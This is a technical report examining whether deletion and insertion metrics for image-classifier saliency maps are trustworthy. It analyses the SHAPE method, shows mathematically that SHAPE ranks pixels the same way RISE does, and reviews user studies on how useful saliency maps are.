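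*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* nevertheless argues that causal features cannot be identified from pixels alone. Pixels are interdependent in complex ways, which makes it hard to isolate and change one causal factor. Neural networks learn correlations but can't separate out the causal ones on their own, yet only causal features keep a classifier accurate when images are corrupted. According to the paper, a saliency map therefore only approximates the causal features at the pixel level, and deletion and insertion can fail as checks on it.

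This argument confuses what makes an animal a cow with what makes a network output "cow". The network's only input is pixels, so grass in the image can affect the output even though it has no bearing on whether the animal is a cow. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), which treats concepts such as "night time" as causes of an image, notes that a fixed classifier's output depends on those concepts only through the image. If replacing the grass changes the output, the grass is a cause of the output.

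An example from Chalupka and colleagues helps to separate what affects a behaviour from what affects a network's prediction of it. A hidden factor makes some behaviour more likely and also puts a vertical bar in the image. Horizontal bars make the behaviour more likely directly. Both kinds of bar predict the behaviour, but painting a vertical bar into an image has no effect on it. A network trained to predict the behaviour from the images may well rely on vertical bars. If it does, painting one in would change the network's output but not the behaviour, and a deletion test would correctly count vertical bars as important to the network.

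There is also some disagreement about whether pixels can cause one another. Chockler and Halpern write that an image's pixels may well be causally connected, and that no current explanation method takes this into account. In the later paper, Chockler and colleagues defend treating pixels as independent. Covering part of a photograph doesn't change the pixels that remain visible, and the correlations between pixels come from the scene in front of the camera. The later paper seems right for testing a network, since the network will accept any grid of numbers. But those correlations are also why a half-masked photograph looks unlike anything in the training data.

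The objection is stronger against using single pixels as the unit of explanation. Chalupka and colleagues say that pixels make up the features of an image, as atoms make up a table, rather than causing them. A viewer or a network usually responds to some function of many pixels, and changing one pixel may barely change any such function. Watson and colleagues recommend larger units that mean something to people, and don't apply their algorithm to raw pixels. For emails, they used the sender, the subject line and a few other parts instead of single words. They doubt that explanations of this general kind can help much when the input has no compact description.

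Larger units, such as LIME's segments, have their own problems. Chockler and colleagues note that LIME performs worse when its segments don't line up with the relevant features. Even a well-chosen segment combines several properties. Greying out a cow's head removes its shape, colour and texture together, so a fall in the probability of "cow" can't show which of them the network was using.

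## How does SHAPE get high scores from maps that people cannot read?

SHAPE, introduced by Chowdhury, Prabhushankar, AlRegib and Deriche in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, is a small variation on RISE. RISE scores a pixel by the classifier's average confidence over the random masks that leave it visible, while SHAPE uses the average loss of confidence over the masks that hide it. Given the same masks, and enough of them, the two methods rank an image's pixels in the same order and therefore get the same deletion and insertion scores, even though the paper describes SHAPE as an inverse of RISE.

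Two of the four SHAPE researchers had criticised the tests two months before they submitted the paper. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations*, a set of lecture slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) argue that people see structures in a scene, not pixels, so a test that adds or removes single pixels encourages unrealistic explanations. A simpler test masks everything outside the highlighted region at once, but it favours maps that highlight more of the image, because the classifier does better when it sees more. As a compromise, they propose removing every pixel below a threshold and plotting accuracy against the compressed size of the masked image in bits.

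### The method

In the notation used for RISE, SHAPE's score for pixel λ is

N(λ) = E[ f(I) − f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 0 ],

the expected drop in class probability, given that the mask hides the pixel. The program estimates it like this:

1. Record f(I), the class probability for the untouched photograph.
2. Draw a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, as RISE does.
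3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, record the class probability, and subtract it from f(I) to get the drop.
4. Add the drop to the running total of each pixel, in proportion to how much the mask darkens that pixel.
5. After 6,000 masks, divide every total by 5,400, the number of masks that hide a pixel on average.

SHAPE's settings differ from those in the RISE paper mainly in the probability of keeping a cell, which is 0.5 in RISE. A SHAPE mask leaves about five of the 49 cells visible. The procedure does not use the deletion or insertion test, so SHAPE does not search for maps with high scores. Chowdhury and colleagues call its maps adversarial because they score well although people can't interpret them. They also consider SHAPE a valid explanation method, on the grounds that its maps show which regions the network needs.

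The goldfish classifier from the account of RISE returns 0.9 when the fish's head is visible and 0.1 otherwise. If the head fills exactly one cell, hiding a head pixel always lowers the confidence by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Masks that hide a pixel of distant water leave the head visible a tenth of the time, so the average confidence is 0.18, a drop of 0.72. The head scores only 0.08 higher than the water because nine in ten of the masks that hide the water pixel also hide the head. With RISE at its usual keep probability of 0.5, the head scores 0.9 and the water 0.5.

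Chowdhury and colleagues write a tilde between f(I) and f(I ⊙ M) without defining it. They describe a change or shift in the prediction, which could mean a signed or an absolute difference. The analysis here uses the signed difference, f(I) − f(I ⊙ M). The choice matters only when masking raises the probability above its original value, which can't happen often for a class that starts near 1 but may well happen for one that starts at 5%.

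### The scores

Chowdhury and colleagues compared four methods on three networks: ResNet50, the deeper ResNet101, and VGG16. They drew the photographs at random from the test set of ImageNet's object-detection task. These are the mean scores:

| Network and test | SHAPE | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion (higher is better) | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
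| ResNet101, insertion (higher is better) | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.701 | 0.687 |
| VGG16, insertion (higher is better) | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| ResNet50, deletion (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.209 | 0.223 |
| ResNet101, deletion (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| VGG16, deletion (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in every row, but it beats RISE in only three of six comparisons. RISE is better on both tests for VGG16 and on deletion for ResNet50. SHAPE's insertion score on ResNet50 is only 0.002 higher than RISE's, so SHAPE clearly beats RISE only on ResNet101.

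Part of that lead comes from RISE's unusually poor deletion score on ResNet101. RISE's score worsens from 0.091 on ResNet50 to 0.150 on ResNet101, while the other three methods' scores improve. The paper doesn't discuss this. If RISE had scored 0.09 on ResNet101 as well, SHAPE would have had little or no advantage on deletion.

The paper does not give the number of photographs or any error bars. In the RISE paper, the standard deviation of RISE's scores over three runs was at most 0.0025, so a gap of 0.002 is a tie. Variation between photographs probably matters more. If the scores of single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over 100 photographs would have a standard error of 0.02, which is larger than three of the six gaps between SHAPE and RISE. Some of this error would cancel if every method explained the same photographs, but the table's caption mentions only that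 the *number* of photographs was the same.

Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50 is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. It is 0.223 here, but Petsiuk and colleagues reported 0.1232. They used different images, which could shift all the scores, but Grad-CAM's insertion score on the same network barely differs between the two papers (0.684 and 0.6766), and RISE's deletion score is slightly better in the newer one. The cause could be a different replacement value or a different way of breaking the many ties in Grad-CAM's maps. SHAPE leads Grad-CAM by 0.119 on this test. Its lead over the older Grad-CAM score would be 0.019, although scores from different sets of images aren't properly comparable.

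The most serious omission is a random baseline like the one Samek and colleagues used. Without it, we can't tell how close any scattered map would come to SHAPE's score of 0.104 on ResNet50.

### The rooster and the shark

Chowdhury and colleagues open with a photograph of a rooster. They consider Grad-CAM's map clearly the better explanation of why the network answered "rooster", and they find SHAPE's much harder to understand. But SHAPE scores better on both metrics, with an area under the deletion curve 76.66% smaller than Grad-CAM's and an area under the insertion curve almost 50% larger.

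The other main example is a photograph for which the network predicts "great white shark". SHAPE scores best of the four methods on both tests, improving on RISE, which comes second, by almost 50%. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cover the picture with high values. SHAPE highlights less of it, and some of what it highlights lies away from the shark.

SHAPE does better in these two examples than it does on average. In the table, its largest average gains over Grad-CAM are 53% on deletion and 23% on insertion, and its deletion gain on VGG16 is 14%. Its largest average gains over RISE, both on ResNet101, are 41% on deletion and 7% on insertion. The two examples show that an unreadable map can beat a readable one by a wide margin, but not how often this happens.

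A third figure shows SHAPE maps of one photograph for three classes, made with ResNet101. In the caption, the classes are bull mastiff (38.42% probability), tiger cat (9.41%) and tabby (4.97%), but in the text, the last two are boxer and doormat. Chowdhury and colleagues find the middle map the easiest to understand and describe the other two as nearly indistinguishable, with splotches all over the image.

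In each case, the researchers judged for themselves that people cannot read the maps, and the paper has no ratings from anyone else. Prabhushankar and AlRegib had warned in their slides that most papers show a few example images instead of collecting large-scale ratings, and that this introduces bias. They recommend asking many people who don't know what the researchers hope to find. They describe how Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by asking 43 online workers to judge maps from two methods for 90 image-question pairs. A similar study of SHAPE would be cheap and would probably confirm that most of the maps are hard to read. It would also measure the share of readable maps, which is currently unknown.

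### Why SHAPE and RISE rank pixels the same way

The derivation in this part is original to this report. It uses the law of total expectation, which here means that the average over all masks is a weighted average of two averages, one over the masks that keep a pixel and one over the masks that hide it.

Let p be the probability of keeping a cell, and let E be the average class probability over all the masked images. S(λ) is the RISE score, the average over masks that keep pixel λ. Write H(λ) for the average over masks that hide it. A share p of the masks keep the pixel and a share 1 − p hide it, so

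E = p · S(λ) + (1 − p) · H(λ).

SHAPE's score is N(λ) = f(I) − H(λ). Solving the equation above for H(λ) and substituting gives

N(λ) = f(I) − E/(1 − p) + (p/(1 − p)) · S(λ).

For a given photograph, network and keep probability, f(I), E and p are the same for every pixel, so the SHAPE score is the RISE score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. SHAPE and RISE therefore rank the pixels in the same order. In the goldfish example, p is 0.1, E is 0.18, and the RISE scores of the head and water are 0.9 and 0.18. The formula gives SHAPE scores of 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the head and 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.72 for the water, so the head ranks higher under both methods.

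The formula also holds for soft masks, whose values run from 0 to 1. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages of cells, with weights that add up to one, so the expected mask value at every pixel is still p.

Deletion and insertion use only a map's ranking of the pixels. With the same masks, in the limit of many samples, SHAPE and RISE must therefore get identical scores on both tests, for every network and photograph. The maps would also look the same, because programs usually stretch a map to fill the whole colour scale before displaying it, which removes the effect of both constants. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) stretches its maps this way.

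Other changes to RISE can also leave the ranking unchanged. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) introduced a "debiased" version that, unlike plain RISE, brings irrelevant regions close to zero. One obvious way to do this is to score each pixel by S(λ) − H(λ), the average when kept minus the average when hidden. By the same algebra, this equals (S(λ) − E)/(1 − p), which ranks the pixels as RISE and SHAPE do. The map is easier to interpret because a pixel that makes no difference scores zero, but its scores on both tests are the same as before.

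Chowdhury and colleagues present RISE as a measure of sufficiency and SHAPE as a measure of necessity. The earlier example with two pairs of patches showed that necessity and sufficiency can favour different maps, but RISE and SHAPE never disagree because both average over the same random backgrounds. If showing a pixel raises the average confidence, hiding it must lower the average confidence, so one number determines the other. Necessity and sufficiency can favour different maps when the backgrounds differ, for example when a test removes a patch from the full photograph but adds it to an empty canvas.

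SHAPE benefits from the same resemblance to the tests as RISE, so it is not surprising that it scores about as well. If RISE's scores are deserved, there is little reason to call SHAPE's undeserved, unless they are explained by the two remaining differences between the methods, the keep probability and sampling error.

### The effect of the keep probability

RISE at 0.5 and SHAPE at 0.1 measure different things, even with unlimited masks. A made-up cat classifier shows how the ranking can change. It returns 0.9 when the ears and nose are both visible. When one of them is missing, it returns 0.3 if the tail is visible and 0 if not.

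| Patch | SHAPE, p = 0.1 | RISE, p = 0.1 | SHAPE, p = 0.5 | RISE, p = 0.5 | Drop when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.891 | 0.306 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0 |
| Ears | 0.870 | 0.117 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.6 |
| Nose | 0.870 | 0.117 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.6 |

SHAPE and RISE rank the parts in the same order at each keep probability. Both rank the tail last at 0.5 but first at 0.1, because at 0.1 a mask rarely shows the ears and the nose together, and the tail can raise the confidence by itself.

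The last column shows the result of removing one patch from the complete picture. Removing the tail has no effect, so SHAPE at 0.1 gives its highest score to the only patch that isn't necessary. In Covert and colleagues' classification, the older occlusion methods score a part by removing it individually. When SHAPE hides a pixel at a keep probability p of 0.1, it also hides about 90% of everything else. It therefore mostly measures which parts help the network when very little is visible, which is closer to sufficiency. SHAPE becomes the individual removal that its description suggests only as p approaches 1.

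A low keep probability doesn't reliably produce high scores either. In the cat example, the order with the tail first gets 0.45 on deletion and 0.35 on insertion, while the order with the tail last gets 0.35 and 0.45, which is better on both tests. Real networks may behave differently, and the best p could vary between networks. This might be why SHAPE beats RISE on ResNet101 but loses to it on VGG16.

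Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on ResNet50 with keep probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and grids from 5 by 5 to 11 by 11, and confirmed that different settings give different maps of the same photograph. They note that the RISE paper doesn't justify its choice of settings.

Chowdhury and colleagues may have used the same keep probability for SHAPE and RISE. They write that they generated 6,000 masks with p = 0.1 "to be used in all our experiments", which may include the RISE baseline. Using p = 0.1 for RISE would not be unusual, since the RISE tool in Euranova's software library uses a mask probability of 0.1 by default. If the two methods shared masks, the keep probability can't explain any of the differences in the table, and all of them, including the large ones on ResNet101, must come from sampling error or from code details that the paper leaves out.

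### How large is the sampling error?

The estimates below are also this report's own. Sampling error affects SHAPE differently from RISE because of how SHAPE uses f(I).

Suppose the network is almost certain about the full photograph, so f(I) is near 1, and nearly every mask lowers the probability to about 0. This is plausible for many photographs, since only five cells stay visible. Each mask then adds about 1 to the total of every pixel it hides, so a pixel's total is roughly the number of masks that hid it. That number has an expected value of 5,400 and a standard deviation of √(6,000 · 0.1 · 0.9), or about 23. Step 5 divides the total by 5,400 regardless of the actual count, so the random choice of masks alone gives the SHAPE score a standard deviation of 23/5,400, or about 0.004, whatever the photograph shows.

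This error matters because real differences between pixels are not much larger. At p = 0.1, the factor p/(1 − p) shrinks every difference in RISE scores to a ninth, so a spread of 0.04 in S becomes 0.0044 in N, about the same size as the error. Interpolation softens the masks and, by this report's calculation, reduces the error's standard deviation by a third, to 0.003. That is still as large as the signal from a spread of about 0.026 in S.

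The exact relation between the two estimates, for one set of masks of any size, is

N̂(λ) = constant + (p/(1 − p)) · Ŝ(λ) − (f(I)/(1 − p)) · m(λ),

where the hats mark estimates and m(λ) is the average value of the sampled masks at pixel λ. The last term contains no information about which pixels matter. It adds to the score of any pixel that the masks hid more often than average. f(I) is the same for every pixel, so it can't affect the true ranking, and its only effect on the estimated ranking is to magnify uneven coverage. Someone who left f(I) out of the program altogether would get exactly RISE's ranking from the same masks, even with only a hundred of them.

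SHAPE's signal gets weaker as the feature that the network needs gets larger. In the goldfish example, the head filled one cell. If the head instead covers k cells and the network needs all of them to be visible, SHAPE's true gap between head and water is 0.8 · pᵏ.

| Cells the network needs | Masks out of 6,000 that show them all, p = 0.1 | True gap, p = 0.1 | True gap, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
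| 1 | 600 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0008 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.00008 | 0.05 |

The error in this example is around 0.004 at p = 0.1 and at most 0.01 at p = 0.5. With a keep probability of 0.5, a head of four cells would still stand out. With 0.1, a head of two cells is visible but blotchy, and a head of three cells disappears. A cell is about 32 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image, so three cells is not a large object. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a thesis on RISE, Sakowicz (2022) notes that small occlusions and a low keep probability make any one mask less likely to capture a whole feature. Sakowicz also warns about masks that hide the entire image, but SHAPE's settings produce only about 34 of these in 6,000.

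RISE needs more masks than people usually use. Brunke and colleagues made three maps of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 32,768 new masks for every map and the standard keep probability of 0.5. They counted a photograph's maps as converged if the distance between them was within a set limit, and only 389 photographs met this criterion. One of the 389, a photograph of a bull mastiff, would have needed more than 8,000 masks.

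In one of their results, RISE converged for a photograph of a goldfish at p = 0.1 but not at 0.5, so a low keep probability doesn't always make maps noisier. But RISE needed nearly all of the 32,768 masks to converge, over five times as many as SHAPE uses, and it lacks the f(I) term that makes SHAPE's maps noisier at a low keep probability.

### Are the scattered maps mostly noise?

Several details in the SHAPE paper fit the idea that uneven coverage causes much of the scatter. Because the masks are smooth, coverage varies smoothly across an image, so the resulting error would appear as blobs about a cell wide rather than fine speckle. This fits the splotches that Chowdhury and colleagues describe. If they reused one set of 6,000 masks throughout, the error would also put the same splotches in the same places on every map, whatever the photograph or class. That would fit their description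 of two of their three maps of one photograph as almost indistinguishable.

Other evidence supports this explanation less well. The error grows with f(I), so in that photograph it should be largest for bull mastiff (f(I) = 38.42%), smaller for tiger cat (9.41%) and smallest for tabby (4.97%). As expected, the tiger cat map is more readable than the bull mastiff map, but the tabby map isn't. The signal for tabby may be weaker too, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

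The mean scores are a stronger objection. SHAPE's mean insertion score beats Grad-CAM's for three networks, and a map made only of coverage error would be unlikely to do that, because it would rank pixels without regard to the photograph. SHAPE's maps probably mix RISE's signal with a good deal of error, in proportions that vary between photographs.

Running RISE and SHAPE on the same masks, at keep probabilities of both 0.1 and 0.5, would test this. Chowdhury and colleagues have released their code, and Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, a separate implementation of RISE, accepts masks prepared in advance. Two details of Facebook's code could spoil the comparison. Its documentation describes p as the probability of hiding a cell, but the code keeps a cell with probability p. This makes no difference at the default of 0.5, but a reader who followed the documentation to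 copy SHAPE's settings would enter 0.9 and get masks that hide only about a tenth of the cells. The code also weights each mask by a sigmoid of the network's raw score, whereas the RISE paper uses the class probability.

Making the error ten times smaller would take 100 times as many masks, or 600,000. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that actually hid it, instead of by 5,400, would remove most of the error without more masks. If the corrected maps became readable and kept their high scores, the unreadable maps would be noisy versions of ordinary RISE maps. If the highlighted places stayed scattered, and two independent sets of masks highlighted the same ones, the network really would be responding to those places when little else is visible.

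A map of −m(λ), the coverage term alone, would supply the missing baseline. It can be computed without a network and has the same blotchy texture as SHAPE's error. If it scored close to SHAPE, the deletion and insertion tests would be giving high scores to a pattern that contains no information about the classifier, a much more serious flaw than any the SHAPE paper reports.

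## Does an unreadable map with a high score show that the metric is wrong?

An unreadable map with a high score doesn't by itself show that the metric is wrong. The complaint about SHAPE is that people can't make sense of its maps, but deletion and insertion test faithfulness, and a map can be faithful without being readable. A flawed metric could also produce such a score, though.

The argument in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* goes roughly like this:

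1. SHAPE's maps beat Grad-CAM's on deletion and insertion.
2. People find most of SHAPE's maps incomprehensible.
3. A good explanation helps its user understand the network and trust it more.
4. So bad explanations can get good scores, and the metrics are flawed.

Premise 1 concerns faithfulness, as far as the tests measure it, while premise 2 concerns plausibility. The conclusion follows only if deletion and insertion should identify explanations that people understand, but Petsiuk and colleagues designed these metrics to keep people out of the evaluation. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe SHAPE as faithful to the model. If they are right, a faithfulness test should give SHAPE a high score.

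One could reply that faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure, or at least not enough. The SHAPE paper ends by calling for objective metrics that match human opinion, and for human assessment until someone finds one. This is a reasonable complaint about how researchers use the tests, since papers often treat a better deletion score as proof of a better explanation overall. SHAPE is a good counterexample to that inference, but it isn't evidence that deletion measures faithfulness badly.

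Premise 3's claim about trust is doubtful anyway. Selvaraju and colleagues found a network that told doctors from nurses by their hairstyles, and the maps were useful because they gave people a reason to trust the network less.

"Incomprehensible" also covers two faults, being unclear and being implausible. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, point out that a map highlighting a dog to explain the label "cat" can be perfectly clear and still implausible. SHAPE's shark map is partly implausible because it marks places away from the shark, while the splotchy maps are unclear. Implausible maps can be very useful. Someone who sees a "cow" map that marks only the grass can guess that the network will fail to recognize a cow on a beach, which nobody could guess from splotches.

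### The case for keeping people out of the test

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a test based on human expectations only measures how closely a map matches what people would mark. Besides the car recognised partly by its road, they give the example of a photograph of two birds and no people, for which ResNet50 gives a 39% probability of "person". The RISE map attributes this mostly to the bird on the left, where nobody would have drawn a box for "person".

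Judging maps by eye can lead to two opposite errors. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the usual one as confirmation bias, where the map highlights the object and the viewer concludes that the network used it. The opposite error is to blame the network for a strange map when the saliency method is at fault. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses the habit of judging by eye in research on text, where papers promote a method by showing heatmaps that agree with a human reading of the sentence.

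Some attractive maps contain no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that certain saliency methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the process that generated its data. They compare these maps to edge detection, which outlines objects without a trained network. People may also learn little from maps they study carefully. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the researchers knew approximately which of two concepts mattered more to each network. Participants using saliency maps identified the right concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

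Kazmierczak and colleagues have built something close to the metric that Chowdhury and colleagues ask for. They had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods, then trained a model, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. The model is worse at predicting whether an explanation is easy to understand, the quality that SHAPE's maps most lack, than whether it matches how the rater would have explained the label. Its rank correlation with the majority rating is about 0.25 for ease of understanding and about 0.50 for the match, against 0.72 and 0.84 for a single human rater.

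They also used the score to steer RISE, replacing the class probability p that normally weights each mask with

w = λ · (PASTA-score) + (1 − λ) · p.

With some weight on the PASTA-score, the maps located objects slightly better. At λ = 1, where the network's output no longer counts, the maps marked areas of interest that weren't there and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting favors human preferences and neglects what the model does.

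The position of Petsiuk and colleagues also has a weakness. On their view, a strange map with a good score may be a discovery about the network. But that discovery can support the score only if there is evidence besides the score that the network relies on the places the map highlights.

### Evidence, damage or noise?

There are at least three ways to account for a map like SHAPE's. The network may really rely on evidence scattered across the picture. Or the test may reward damage, because holes in enough places disrupt the network wherever they fall. Or the map may be mostly sampling noise, with enough of RISE's signal left to earn a good score. These accounts predict different results:

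| Experiment | Scattered evidence | Damage | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the map again with new random masks | Splotches stay in place | No prediction | Splotches move |
| Use 100 times as many masks | Map stays scattered | No prediction | Map becomes readable and scores at least as well |
| Fill deleted pixels with something less disruptive than grey | SHAPE keeps its lead over Grad-CAM | Lead shrinks or disappears | SHAPE keeps its lead |
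| Score a photograph using the map of a different one | Scores get much worse | Scores barely change | Scores get worse |

Only damage would make the score undeserved. If the network uses scattered evidence, the map deserves its high score and viewers have misjudged it. If the map is a noisy version of a good one, the test has detected a signal that people can't see through the noise, which is arguably a point in the test's favour. The worst case for the metric would be noise and damage occurring together, which is also possible. Random splotches would then score well because any splotches would.

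Chowdhury and colleagues ran none of these experiments, and inspecting the maps more closely can't replace them, because a scattered map is consistent with all three accounts. Some indirect evidence suggests that the networks' use of scattered parts of the image doesn't fully explain the maps. Two of SHAPE's three maps for one photograph are nearly the same although they explain different classes, and a network would probably need different places to recognise a mastiff and a doormat. RISE's maps also get about the same PASTA-score as Grad-CAM's (3.11 and 3.15, against 1.85 for a third method), so people would probably find ordinary RISE maps readable. SHAPE ranks pixels in the same order as RISE when both use the same masks and enough of them. SHAPE's unreadable maps are therefore more likely to come from its low keep probability or its number of masks than from the networks.

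*ConEx* (2026) introduces a method that gets the best insertion and deletion scores of the nine it compares on bird photographs, and also the best results in an evaluation of how understandable the maps are. On one network its insertion score is 59.5% and its deletion score 8.2%, against 55.7% and 12.6% for Grad-CAM. Good scores don't require unreadable maps, at least on these photographs. If someone found a readable map that scored better than SHAPE's on the same photograph and network, it would be hard to defend SHAPE's map as the best account of what the network uses.

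### Do the scores predict whether a map helps people?

Usefulness is a fairer standard than appearance for judging saliency maps. If maps with better scores reliably helped people more, researchers might be able to dismiss SHAPE as a curiosity.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 participants. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers, and in most groups also a saliency map for each image. The person then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. A saliency method's Utility score is its users' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who never saw a map, combined over the three rounds.

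The results depended heavily on the task. One classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the last round, people shown Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers with 84% accuracy, against 63% for people without maps, and Grad-CAM had the highest Utility score, 1.34. For another classifier, which separated two families of leaves, the best methods were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Both scored 1.13. For a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method did better than showing no maps.

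Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with deletion scores and found a weak relationship that may even be negative. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. Each task had only six methods, so I wouldn't put much weight on the relationship being negative, but there is no sign of the strong positive relationship a benchmark should have. They didn't test insertion.

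Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested both in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their analysis covers 166 graduates in information technology. Each saw maps of ResNet50 from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly.

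| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average error of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.127 | 18.1 points |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.850 | 0.069 | 20.3 points |
| LIME | 0.874 | 0.128 | 21.3 points |

The method with the best insertion score was the one that helped people most, while a different method had the best deletion score. Within a method, the pattern reverses. Among users of Guided Backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates. For Guided Backpropagation, a 0.1 improvement in deletion score was associated with an error about 4 points smaller. Better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates among users of LIME and had no significant relationship with estimates in the other two groups. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between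 classes, and with only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could produce associations like these.

The three groups in that study did not differ in their trust in the maps or the classifier, or in their satisfaction, even though Grad-CAM users made better estimates. This matters for research that relies on ratings, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure how people feel about a map, which can differ from what they learned from it.

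A third study that often comes up in this debate provides no direct evidence about deletion or insertion, because it tests other metrics. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to accept or reject a network's labels, then compared the users' accuracy with three measures of how well a map overlaps a human-drawn box around the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, which is evidence against metrics based on human expectations.

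In their experiment on ImageNet photographs, people who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 72.6% of the time. People who saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier were right 72.1% of the time, and people who saw only the network's confidence were right 72.4% of the time. So on this task a map with no connection to the network did about as well as Grad-CAM, and neither helped. In Colin and colleagues' study, where people had to predict the classifier's output rather than the correct label, maps that ignored the classifier lowered accuracy in two of the three tasks. Asking people to predict the classifier's output therefore seems to be a better way to tell informative maps from uninformative ones.

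People can also be wrong about which maps are unreadable. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Colin and colleagues included plain gradients, which tied for best on the leaf images. The tasks were different, but the disagreement is a reason to test SHAPE's maps on users before calling them useless.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) ran something close to the insertion test on people. They showed 62 participants ten photographs of happy or angry faces, revealing between 5% and 60% of the pixels in the order of a saliency map, and gave the same masked faces to a network. People recognised the emotion earliest with Guided Backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and latest with plain gradients. For the network, the order of the methods was not stable,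 and plain gradients sometimes worked best. People and networks apparently need different pixels, so a map can't be ideal for both. Recognising an emotion from some of a face's pixels also doesn't show that a person understands why a network called the face angry.

Low correlations are less surprising given how little saliency maps help people in general. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that people learned from the maps about some features a network was sensitive to, but that the maps hardly helped them predict its output on new images. A review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), concludes that other kinds of explanation usually outperform saliency maps. Colin and colleagues suspect that the format itself is the problem. A map shows *where* the network found its evidence but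 not *what* it found there, and knowing that a network relies on a fox's ears is little use if both kinds of fox have similar ears. In their data, maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Even a perfectly faithful map could therefore fail to help people, and improving the deletion test would not fix this.

### Judging a map by the user's question

A map can also seem wrong because it explains something other than what the viewer wanted to know. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose sorting users' questions in two ways. The first is whether the user wants to know why the network predicted "husky", or why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". The second is whether the question is about a narrow class such as huskies or a broad group such as dogs. A map that marks the texture of the fur makes sense if the question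 is about huskies and shih-tzus, but it would puzzle someone who wants to know why the network predicted a dog rather than a cat.

They propose four metrics for different kinds of question. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", the program blacks out the most important 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and computes

CCS = area under the curve of [ p(shih-tzu) − p(husky) ],

where higher is better. The other three metrics compare a class with its group, compare one group with another, or measure the loss of confidence across a whole group.

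The subtraction helps somewhat with the problem of damage. Suppose the network starts with 0.90 for husky and 0.05 for shih-tzu, a difference of −0.85. If blacking out the pixels chosen by one map merely confuses the network, both probabilities fall towards zero and the difference rises towards zero. If a second map removes the pixels that distinguish a husky from other dogs, the network might return 0.10 and 0.50, a difference of +0.40. Ordinary deletion would give the first map the better score, because its best possible result is zero, while the new metric would give the second map the better score.

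This approach addresses one of SHAPE's faults better than an appeal to readability does. Two nearly identical maps for two classes can't explain why the network chose one class over the other, however good their separate deletion scores are, and this objection doesn't depend on anyone's taste in heatmaps. But Elisha and colleagues still rely on hiding pixels and recording the network's response. They report similar trends when they replace pixels with blur or noise instead of black, which is reassuring for the methods they tested. The metrics are based on the user's question, but they don't measure whether the user understands the answer.

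### What human judgement can settle

Only people can judge whether they can read a map, and an experiment can show whether it helps them with a particular task. But they can't tell by looking at the map whether the network used the marked pixels. At best, they can use the map and see whether their predictions about the network improve.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to measuring faithfulness by users' performance, but the highlighted punctuation in their example helps only users who see it while judging the prediction. Colin and colleagues remove the maps before the test, so people must rely on what they learned about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention this kind of task, called forward simulation, as a way to measure how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions.

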